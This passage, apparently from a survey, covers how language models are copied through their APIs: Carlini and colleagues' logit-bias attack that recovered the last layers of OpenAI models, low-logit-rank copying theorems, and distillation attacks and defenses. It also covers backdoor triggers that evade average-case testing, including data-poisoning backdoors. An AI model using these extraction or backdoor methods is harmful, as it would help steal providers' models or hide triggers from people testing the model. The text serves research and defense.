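A single disagreement among 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate to about 0.16%. This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, so testing average fidelity takes few queries even for a very large model.

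The certificate applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Suppose the copy is wrong on every input of some unusual type, which makes up 0.05% of the test distribution. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 tests include none of these inputs. If half of an attacker's inputs are of that type, the copy is wrong half the time, even though the certificate was correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on held-out applications. The checks can confirm that the classifier is accurate on typical customers, but they can't show that it has no hidden rule for approving anyone who changes the last digits of the requested amount in a secret way.

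### Are deployed models worst cases?

Few providers design a model to be as hard as possible to copy, so the worst cases may have little bearing on deployed models. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) give some theoretical support for this view in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*. They prove that for any fixed input distribution, depth and average error, an efficient algorithm can learn most networks with random weights to within that error if the layers are wide enough. Such networks are close to low-degree polynomials, which are easy to learn.

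"Efficient" here means that the number of samples is polynomial in the size of the network, but the exponent can be huge. For one hidden layer and an error of 0.1, the exponent in Daniely and colleagues' general bound is over a million, up to a constant factor. The result shows that the exponential lower bounds don't apply to most shallow random networks, but it doesn't give a usable query budget. They also cite a proof that some networks with two hidden layers remain hard to learn after small random changes to their weights, so the hard cases aren't limited to networks with finely tuned weights.

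Language models use attention layers to combine information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a simple model with one attention head and width d using a number of queries proportional to d². With several heads, queries can't determine the parameters without further assumptions, but functional equivalence can still be possible. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives conditions under which a copier can build a functional equivalent of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with one layer.

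None of these results tests whether narrow bumps occur in networks not designed to have them. Berner and colleagues looked for them by training copies of small random ReLU networks with one or three inputs, using up to 100,000 samples. The largest error stayed well above the average error and, with one input, seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about ten times the average, because the target had spikes that fell between the samples. So bumps do arise by chance, but these were small, and the experiment didn't include networks trained on real data.

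One reason to expect deployed models to be easier to copy is that they learn their behaviour from examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko considers triggers that an attacker installs by adding labelled examples to the training data. If a model can learn a rule from a certain number of examples, anyone with as many examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the rule too. A trigger installed this way therefore can't be cryptographically hard to learn. The argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' signature mechanism, because they build it into the model directly.

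Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a secret rule about them. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a second model trained on the same number of labelled examples recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither model did better than chance.

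The argument assumes that the copier has examples containing the trigger, but finding those examples is the hard part when the trigger is rare. The argument also applies only to what the target learned from its training labels. The target's mistakes and its answers on unfamiliar inputs also depend on chance details of training, so repeating the training may reproduce its skill at the task but not its exact behaviour.

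Jagielski and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared 90 copies of a clothing classifier with the target. Nearly all the copies gave the same label on about half of the test images, the most typical ones. They disagreed more often on unusual images.

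## Learning a language model from its log-probabilities

A language model's last step is to multiply a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. Because this step is linear, a copier who sees enough of the results can recover the matrix with the tools of linear system identification. The same tools could copy the rest of the model if its behaviour over many tokens depended on a small hidden state that changes linearly. Language models come closer to this than their architecture would suggest, but not close enough for the existing theorem to cover them.

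### Recovering the last layer

For each prompt p, a language model calculates a hidden state g(p), which is a list of h numbers. The number h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · g(p)

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 8,192 numbers.

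In an invented model with four tokens and a width of 2, three prompts might give these logits:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third row is the second minus the first. The row for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so the table has rank 2 no matter how many prompts the copier tries.

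Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure a model's width from its answers. They sent more than h random prompts, stacked the logits in a table and calculated its rank. Rounding errors add many tiny singular values, so they took the rank to be the point where the singular values drop most sharply. They checked the method on open models, whose widths are public:

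| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

GPT-2 Small looks like a failure, but the model turned out to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

As in the Ho–Kalman method, a singular value decomposition splits the same table into factors, one of which is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. This matrix represents a change of coordinates for the hidden state, and for LLaMA 7B it leaves about 17 million of the layer's 131 million numbers undetermined. When Carlini and colleagues corrected for this change, the typical error in a recovered weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights. They prove that a copier could in principle halve the number of unknowns, leaving only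 an unknown rotation or reflection, but that no one can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer.

### What it cost on production models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all the logits. Some APIs returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let callers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. OpenAI's API accepted biases of up to 100 for as many as 300 tokens.

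Logit biases and the top five log-probabilities were together enough to recover every logit. The copier adds a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Suppose the bias is 20, and the API returns log-probabilities of −8 for the original top token and −1 for one of the lifted tokens. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so that amount cancels when the copier subtracts one log-probability from the other. The lifted token's true logit is 13 below the original top token's, because −8 − (−1) + 20 = 13.

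Each query of this kind reveals four logits, so covering a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 12,500 queries per prompt. Recovering the last layer of a model with a width of 2,048 takes about 26 million queries. Finding only the width takes about a million, because it needs the logits of just over 2,048 tokens for each prompt.

Using short queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI approved the extractions beforehand and helped confirm that the method worked.

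After the disclosure, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that uses only biases. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a copier can approximate the last layer even from an API that returns only the order of the tokens. Limiting the ranking to a small enough number of top tokens prevents this. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits slightly so that the copier can't estimate the rank accurately.

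The last layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, about 2% in LLaMA 7B, and a copier who has W but not g can't predict any tokens. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) concludes that the parameters just below the last layer are largely non-identifiable, so more queries would not reveal them.

### Histories, futures and a hidden state for text

Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require recovering its inner layers. For a linear system, the rank of the Hankel matrix is the size of the smallest state that produces the same behaviour, and the same idea applies to strings of symbols.

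*Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2019) describes a table whose rows are the beginnings of strings and whose columns are the endings. Each entry is the number that a function f assigns to the combined string. The table's rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes f. A weighted automaton with n states keeps a list of n numbers, multiplies it by the matching matrix for each symbol it reads, and combines the numbers into one output at the end. If the alphabet has only one symbol, the matrix is always the same, and the outputs for strings of increasing length form the impulse response of a linear system.

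Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, fill such a table with logits. They call it the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history h, such as "The chef opened the". Each column is a future f, such as "oven and took out the", together with a candidate for the next token z, such as "bread". The entry is

L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

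Subtracting the average removes the softmax's normalizing term, which is not a linear function of the hidden state. A model has logit rank d if every table of histories and futures has rank at most d.

A toy model shows how this works. It writes three random bits and then a fourth. If bits 1 and 3 contain an odd number of ones, the fourth bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. With the first two bits as the history and the third as the future, the entries for a final 1 are:

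| History | Future 0 | Future 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 01 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 11 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

Two of the rows are the other two multiplied by −1, so this table has rank 1 and a single number can serve as the state. The state starts at 1. A 1 in position 1 or 3 multiplies it by −1, and every other bit leaves it unchanged. At the end, the logit of a final 1 is −1.1 times the state.

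Golowich and colleagues prove that this works in general. A model has logit rank d at every split between history and future if and only if the following equations can describe it, with a state of d numbers:

next token ~ softmax(B x)

x → A_z x after token z

The matrices may also change from one position in the text to the next. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduced the version whose matrices don't change with position, as a language model that people could interpret. It is a linear system in which the latest token determines the matrix A.

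| | Linear system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Row | A pulse some steps ago | A history |
| Column | The output some steps later | A future and a candidate next token |
| Entry | The response to the pulse | The centred logit |
| What the rank gives | The number of state variables | The size of the state in the switched model |

The narrow last layer guarantees a low rank only when the futures are empty and the table covers just the next token. Suppose a model has a width of 1 and a vocabulary of ten tokens, and its hidden state after each string of six tokens is an arbitrary number. If each string is split into three tokens of history and three of future, these numbers fill a 1,000 by 1,000 table for each candidate next token, and the table's rank can be 1,000. If real models have a low logit rank, it must be because of what they have learnt.

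### Where random text fails and chosen queries succeed

A model with a small state can still be hard to learn from its ordinary output. One example is noisy parity, which is the earlier puzzle of the light and its 100 switches with noise added. It extends the toy model to 100 random bits followed by one that depends on a secret subset of them. All that matters about a history is whether its secret bits contain an odd or even number of ones, so there are at most two distinct rows, and Golowich and colleagues give the model a state of two numbers.

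Each random text gives one linear equation about the subset, and 10% of the equations are wrong. If they were all correct, ordinary algebra would solve the problem. Even with the errors, a few hundred texts contain enough information to determine the subset, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it, and cryptographers rely on the assumption that none exists.

A copier who can choose the first 100 bits still needs only one query per position, because the log-probabilities of the last bit show which value is more likely despite the noise. If the API returns a sampled bit instead, the copier can repeat each query 21 times and take the majority, which takes 2,100 queries and fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

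Learning from chosen queries goes back to Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The learner tries to reconstruct a finite automaton, a machine that accepts some strings and rejects others. It chooses strings, asks whether the machine accepts each one, and records the answers in a table with string beginnings as rows and endings as columns. Each distinct row represents a state. When the table looks complete, the learner proposes a machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals.

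An API can answer Angluin's first type of question but not the second, which asks where a copy is wrong. The copier has to look for errors by comparing the copy with the target on sampled text.

Later work moved from automata to models that generate text randomly. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state moves randomly among d values, and each value has its own probabilities for emitting tokens. Because these models can also contain noisy parities, Gaurav Mahajan, Sham Kakade and two co-authors studied conditional queries in 2023, which let the learner choose a history and see samples of what follows. Their method for sampled answers requires the model to meet an extra condition. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2025), by Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra, removes that condition and covers every model whose table of probabilities has low rank, including all hidden Markov models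 with few states.

Modern language models aren't in this class. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the likely continuations of two different passages hardly overlap, so no passage's row of probabilities is a weighted sum of the other rows. Logits avoid this problem because they also reflect the relative likelihoods of unlikely continuations.

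Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved two theorems for a copier who can send any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. The first, from October 2025, covers models whose logit rank is exactly d. The second, from December, covers models whose logit rank is only approximately d, with a small average error on typical text. In both cases, the number of queries grows polynomially with d, the vocabulary, the length of the text and 1/ε, where ε is the total variation distance between copy and target, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts.

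Both theorems guarantee accuracy only on average. Golowich and colleagues note of their October method that part of a model's rank may come from strings too rare for any efficient algorithm to find. A copy could therefore meet the guarantee and still fail to reproduce the model's response to a three-token trigger.

### How the algorithm builds a copy

The December algorithm builds up a list of histories and futures until they represent everything the target normally does. In outline, it works as follows:

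1. Start with one future for each position in the text.
2. Sample many histories from the target. At each position, pick a small basis of histories, such that the row of nearly any other history is a weighted sum of the basis rows with no weight larger than 2.
3. Sample fresh texts from the target. Read each one token by token, and find weights that express the text so far in terms of the basis.
4. Use these weights to predict the logits for futures that are not on the list, and compare the predictions with the target's answers.
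5. If a prediction is wrong, add that future to the list and go back to step 2. If all the predictions are close, stop.

The finished copy consists of the basis, the list of futures and the recorded logits. It generates text by repeating step 3 on its own output, without querying the target again.

A wrong prediction in step 4 plays the same role as a counterexample in Angluin's algorithm. Each future that the algorithm adds reveals a direction of the state that the earlier futures missed. A state of d numbers has only d independent directions, so the algorithm can add only about d futures at each position, up to logarithmic factors. Van Waarde's online method for linear systems stops for a similar reason.

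The algorithm can't just sample a large set of futures at the start, because weighted sums of logits can make rare tokens important. Suppose the logits of two tokens are 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. The second token is so unlikely in both cases that samples would almost never include it. Dividing these logits by 40, as a weighted sum can, raises the second token's probability to 27% in the first case and 38% in the second.

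Errors could also build up over a long text. If the algorithm calculated each set of weights from the previous one, the weights could grow at every token by a factor as large as the number of histories in the basis. With 100 histories and 20 tokens, the weights could only be guaranteed to stay below about 10⁴⁰. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by using a linear program (a standard optimisation method) to solve for the weights at all positions together while keeping every weight within a fixed limit.

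Their algorithm's queries stay close to ordinary text. Each query joins the beginning of one sampled text to part of another, with at most one arbitrary token at the join. This matters because a real model's table may have low rank only for typical histories and futures. Liu and Moitra's earlier algorithm could drift towards strings that the target would almost never generate, where the low-rank approximation might fail.

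The theorem's bound on the number of queries is far too large to be practical. For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V and rank d, it is proportional to T¹³d⁴V⁴/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With T = 20, d = 100, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10⁴⁹ queries if the constant is 1. The theorem shows that the number of queries is polynomial, and a practical version might use far fewer than this bound.

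### How low the rank of real models is

Golowich and colleagues measured extended logit matrices for small open models, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. They cut passages of Wikipedia, code, mathematics and other text into up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. A full matrix would have about ten trillion entries, so for each future they usually kept only the 50 most likely next tokens.

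No table had an exactly low rank, but the singular values fell steadily. For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error however large the table grows, but when it is below 0.5, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374, which suggests that the low-rank structure comes from training. In the trained version, the structure appeared early in training.

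An exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above 0.5. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to rank^−0.036, so halving it takes more than 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also found that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. They expect the same pattern to hold for the table of all histories and futures, but a small further drop would bring the exponent below 0.5.

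This structure can be used to generate text. In one experiment with OLMo-1b, researchers wrote the row of a Wikipedia passage as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other passages. They then applied the same weights to the model's logits after those other passages to generate the next 15 tokens. Willems' lemma is similarly used to build new behaviour from recorded windows. The continuations read well and used the context of the original passage. When the weights came from one-token predictions alone, the first token or so was usually reasonable, but the text soon got worse.

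Relations between histories were also similar across different trained models. A copier might therefore be able to use an open model to learn in advance which histories can stand in for others. The experiments did not test whether this saves queries.

Some of the low rank may come from language itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counted how often each token followed given contexts in a model's training data. Logits of rank 2,560 fitted these frequencies far better than even the largest trained models in the study. The result covers only one token ahead, and it is not known whether it would hold for a larger sample of contexts.

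### The theorem against the measurements

For the December theorem, Golowich and colleagues directly measured the average error of approximations with ranks from 5 to 500, using OLMo2-1b with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. The error was almost the same in smaller parts of the table, which supports the assumption that it would stay low in larger ones. But as the rank increased, the error fell only in proportion to about rank^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

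The theorem requires the error to be smaller than about rank^−9.5. The two rates diverge quickly:

| Change in rank | Measured error falls by a factor of | Error allowed by the theorem falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.07 | 724 |
| 100 times larger | 1.6 | 10¹⁹ |

A higher rank makes the mismatch worse, because the error the theorem allows shrinks much faster than the approximation improves. Longer texts and larger vocabularies shrink the allowed error further. For the earlier example of 20 tokens, rank 100 and ε = 0.1, the average error in the logits would have to be below about 10⁻⁸⁸ if the constant is 1, which is far smaller than the rounding errors in any real model. So the theorem does not yet guarantee a useful copy of OLMo2-1b or any model like it.

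Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask whether an algorithm could succeed if this requirement did not depend polynomially on the rank. Even with such an algorithm, the measured error would decline slowly as the rank grows. If the number of queries still grew as the fourth power of the rank, halving the approximation error would take about a trillion times as many queries.

Golowich and colleagues used a simplified version of the algorithm to copy TinyStories-8M, a very small model with about eight million parameters that generates children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The text is mostly grammatical but doesn't make sense. They give two samples and did not measure fidelity, so the experiment shows that the method can produce readable text but not how closely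 the copy matches the target.

Such a copy may also be large. A switched linear model with a state of 4,000 numbers needs a matrix of 16 million entries for each token in the vocabulary, so a single token's matrix could have twice as many entries as the target has parameters.

The algorithm also needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, but OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a copier could learn every model of low logit rank efficiently from sampled tokens alone.

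## How much each API answer reveals

An API that returns a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary reveals far more per query than one that returns a single sampled token. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the answers, starting with how many bits each can hold.

### A counting bound

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. An answer with A possible values carries at most log₂A bits, which is 1 bit for a label from two classes and about 16.6 bits for one token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

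Suppose there are M possible targets, all of which behave differently. After one query, the copier's record can take at most A forms, after two queries A², and after N queries Aᴺ. Choosing each query after seeing the last answer doesn't increase this number, because the record so far determines the next query. If Aᴺ is smaller than M, at least two targets produce the same record, and the copier can't tell them apart. Identifying every possible target with certainty therefore requires

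N ≥ log₂M / log₂A

The numerator is the number of bits needed to single out one target, and the denominator is the most bits one answer can carry. Guessing barely helps, because if all M targets are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is at most Aᴺ/M, even when the answers are random. A copier who is ten bits short has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

Some copying methods can reach the bound. For the light with 100 switches, the bound is 100 one-bit answers, and flipping one switch at a time takes that many. The largest network Carlini and colleagues attacked had 100,352 parameters. If the parameters and the answers all have 64 bits, the bound is about 100,000 queries, and their attack used 30 times as many. With two-class labels, which give at most one bit each, the bound would rise to about 6.4 million.

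A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, has 4 × 10¹² bits of weights. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 reveals at most 16.6 bits. If any combination of weights were possible, and each made the model behave differently, recovering the weights from text would therefore take at least 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens. The table gives the minimum for other kinds of answer, assuming the same vocabulary and 16 bits for each log-probability.

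| What the API returns | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 4 × 10¹² bits |
|---|---|---|
| A label from two classes | 1 | 4 × 10¹² |
| One token | 16.6 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| The 20 most likely tokens and their log-probabilities | About 650 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| 5,000 tokens of written reasoning | 83,000 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| The log-probabilities of all 100,000 tokens | 1.6 million | 2.5 × 10⁶ |

Written reasoning puts more tokens into each request, but the total is still 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens, and the copier pays by the token. The figure for the full set of log-probabilities overstates what the copier learns, because the last layer calculates all of them from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. At 16 bits each, LLaMA 7B's 32,000 log-probabilities would fill 512,000 bits. Once a copier has recovered the last layer, only the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state are new, and they fill 65,536 bits.

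### Why most answers carry less than the maximum

An answer with A possible values carries the full log₂A bits only if all A values were equally likely beforehand. The ten-pixel box from the section on uniform accuracy has 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible positions. If each answer shows only whether the output is zero, the counting bound is 80 queries, but finding the box can take 10²⁴. Nearly all the answers are zero, as the copier expected, so each zero carries almost no information.

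Random sampling also reduces how much an answer can reveal. The information an answer gives about the target is the copier's uncertainty about the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the copier knew the target. In the noisy version of the light puzzle, the last bit looks like a fair coin toss to a copier who doesn't know the subset, so the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. Someone who knew the subset would still predict the last bit wrongly 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Each sample therefore carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of samples rises from 100 to about 190.

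If an API returns only sampled tokens, estimating a token probability of 0.3 with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 repeats of the query. Log-probabilities don't have this sampling noise.

Each sampled token reveals less about the target as the copy improves. For a copier who predicts as well as their knowledge allows, the average information in a token equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target's probabilities and the copier's prediction, which is zero when the two match. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, trained copies of a small language model on its full set of probabilities, and the average divergence was about 0.42 nats (0.6 bits) by the end of training. A sampled token would give a copier at that stage roughly 0.6 bits of information about the target, although one token from this model's vocabulary could in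 principle carry 17.2 bits.

Even a model that always picks its most likely token can give different answers to the same query. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, used the language model Qwen3-32B to sort financial headlines into 35 classes. When the model reasoned before answering, its labels from two sessions agreed only about 88% of the time. The hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups requests, and over hundreds of tokens these differences can change the answer.

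### Why a useful copy may need far fewer bits

The figure of 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens applies to recovering arbitrary weights exactly. A copier who accepts small errors has fewer candidates to tell apart. For example, a number between 0 and 1, stored at 16 bits, has 65,536 possible values. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, 50 evenly spaced guesses cover the range, and choosing among them takes 5.6 bits instead of 16. When fidelity is measured as an average, the hidden box's 2⁸⁰ possible positions count as one candidate.

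Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits further, because the candidates are no longer equally likely. Both effects fit into one formula. Let P be the probability, before the first query, that the copier's best guess is already close enough to the target. After N queries, the copier ends up with one of at most Aᴺ copies, and each had at most a probability P of being close enough. The chance of success is therefore at most P × Aᴺ, and certain success requires

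N ≥ log₂(1/P) / log₂A

When the copier needs an exact match and has M equally likely candidates, P is 1/M and the formula gives the earlier bound. If the copier's best guess already has a one in 1,000 chance of being good enough, the bound is about ten bits, which is less than a single token can carry. Nobody knows P for a deployed language model, so we can't use the formula to calculate the minimum number of tokens needed for a useful copy.

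Suppose a provider fine-tuned an open model by adding ten million 16-bit weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A copier who knows which model the provider used and where the new weights go has to recover at most 1.6 × 10⁸ bits. At 16.6 bits per token, the minimum falls from 240 billion tokens to under ten million, before any allowance for error.

In Ghita and colleagues' work on headlines, the target's answers supplied even less information. A label from 35 classes carries at most 5.1 bits, so their largest set of 400,000 labels held at most about two million bits. The copies had billions of parameters, but each started as a cut-down version of the target, and nearly everything in it came from that starting point. For training on labels alone, they used a similar count to decide how many adjustable parameters to add to a copy, choosing more than enough to hold the information in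 the labels.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Ghita and Desai tested how much of the target's output a copy needs by changing only the number of probabilities it learnt from. The target was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The copies started from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and all trained on the same 536,258 conversations. At each position, a copy learnt from either the full set of probabilities or only the largest ones, rescaled to add up to 1.

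Cutting the list to 15 tokens made no visible difference on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions. Averaged over three training runs, the copies scored 47.7% with 15 tokens and 47.4% with all 151,936. The 15-token lists took 116 GB to store for 906 million positions, or about 1,000 bits per position. Full lists of 16-bit scores would take 2.4 million bits per position.

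Many of the discarded probabilities were close to zero. When the target predicted reasoning text, its top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. The copies always chose their most likely token on the test, so errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens rarely affected the score.

Training on the probabilities of only 15 tokens preserved the copies' task performance but reduced their fidelity. They disagreed more with the target's complete distribution than copies trained on all of it. The shortened training objective depends only on the proportions among the tokens it keeps, so a copy could give those 15 tokens half as much total probability as the target does, in the right proportions, and incur no penalty.

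The test scores also can't show that 15 tokens are enough to pass on a target's abilities. Every copy, including those trained on the full distribution, scored lower than Qwen3-1.7B did before any of this training, a drop Ghita and Desai attribute to the training text. The experiment shows only that shortening the list did no further harm.

The minimum length of the list depends on the model. A larger pair of Qwen3 models gave the same result with 15 tokens. With a pair of Nemotron models, 131 tokens were enough, but copies trained on 26 or 13 tokens never produced the marker that ends their reasoning, so they gave no answer that could count. Ghita and Desai had avoided this problem with Qwen3 by always keeping its reasoning markers on the list.

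### Text against log-probabilities

More bits per answer don't guarantee a more capable copy. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods of training a four-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics, using the same larger target model and the same problems for each method. They averaged each method's scores over four sets of competition problems.

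| Training method | What the target supplies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Imitating the target's solutions | Text | 17.3% |
| Learning from the target's scores for each token of the copy's own attempts (two versions) | Logits | 32.8% and 35.3% |
| Learning from the target's written criteria for the copy's own attempts | Text | 45.9% |

The target scored 56.5%. In the most successful method, the target writes four solutions to each problem. It then compares them with eight attempts by the copy, lists four to 12 criteria for a good solution, and checks each attempt against those criteria. The copy trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for meeting more of the criteria.

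This comparison shows that the choice of queries can matter more than the number of bits in each answer. Both of the more successful approaches query the target about the copy's own attempts, so the answers give information about mistakes the copy actually makes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output, because the training method and the number of queries also change.

Hong and colleagues also tested the two kinds of feedback on a fixed set of solutions. The criteria ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. The target's log-probabilities did so only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Log-probabilities measure how closely a solution resembles what the target would write, so a fluent mistake can score higher than an unusual but correct argument.

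A copier who wants fidelity needs that resemblance. In Mansurov and colleagues' work on hidden triggers, for example, logits passed a refusal on to the copy, while thousands of text answers did not. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy at mathematics, so their results don't show which kind of output gives higher fidelity.

A better training method can also get more out of the same text. A copy trained only to imitate the target's answers isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, and its training data has no examples of what to avoid. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded how each copy answered the prompts before training, then trained it to prefer the target's answers to its own. The target was GPT-5-Chat, and the copies had between three and 14 billion parameters. The method matched or beat the best existing text-only methods in 15 of 16 comparisons, and collecting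 the copies' own answers required no further queries to the target.

### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The final answer to a multiple-choice question with four options carries at most two bits, while the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured how much this extra text helps a model trained to copy another. Two open models solved about 280,000 questions each, mostly in medicine and mathematics, and other models rewrote the reasoning to between 9% and 21% of its original length.

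Copies trained on the full reasoning were the most accurate in every comparison, and those trained on shortened versions kept between 89% and 96% of that accuracy. A copy with nine billion parameters reached 86.2% accuracy with full reasoning, 83.0% and 81.5% with two shortened versions, and 78.1% with answers alone. Griot and colleagues kept only the questions that the target had answered correctly, so its answers gave the copies almost nothing that an answer key wouldn't, and anything else they learnt from the target came from its reasoning.

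Which tokens the copier has also matters. Griot and colleagues truncated some of the full reasoning to the same number of tokens as a shortened version. The two texts had the same maximum number of bits, but the shortened version usually produced a copy that was as good or better, especially when the copy was small.

In their work on headlines, Ghita and colleagues also found that training copies on written reasoning as well as labels took fewer examples and restored some of the general knowledge the copies had lost when they were cut down. Training on labels alone left that knowledge no better or damaged it further. But when training on reasoning gave every token equal weight, the copies didn't reliably learn to classify, because the few label tokens counted for so little among hundreds of reasoning tokens.

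Some providers show users only a summary of the reasoning, and two of them have measured how this affects copies of their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) compared copies trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 with copies trained on summaries. According to a Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the copies scored 80.4% with full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

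The two scores differ by 43 problems, too many to explain by the choice of problems alone. Training on full reasoning instead of summaries cut failures by about 30%. But the copy trained on summaries still solved more than two-thirds of the problems, and the two scores don't show how many it could have solved before training.

A second comparison appears in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026. OpenAI trained two copies from the same starting model on programming and defensive security tasks, one with summaries and the other with full reasoning, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the scores on two security tests, with the copies allowed about 520,000 tokens of reasoning:

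| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

When reasoning was limited to about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the copy trained on summaries led 18.0% to 13.6%. One possible reason is that a copy trained on long reasoning also writes long reasoning and reaches the limit before it finishes. Griot and colleagues' copies wrote 3 to 19 times as much when trained on the full text.

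Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro but widened it on ExploitBench. The gap can also close. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that copies trained on approximate reasoning improved as much as copies trained on the full text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can teach a copy skills that the target's answers left out, but it reveals nothing more about the target's own mistakes.

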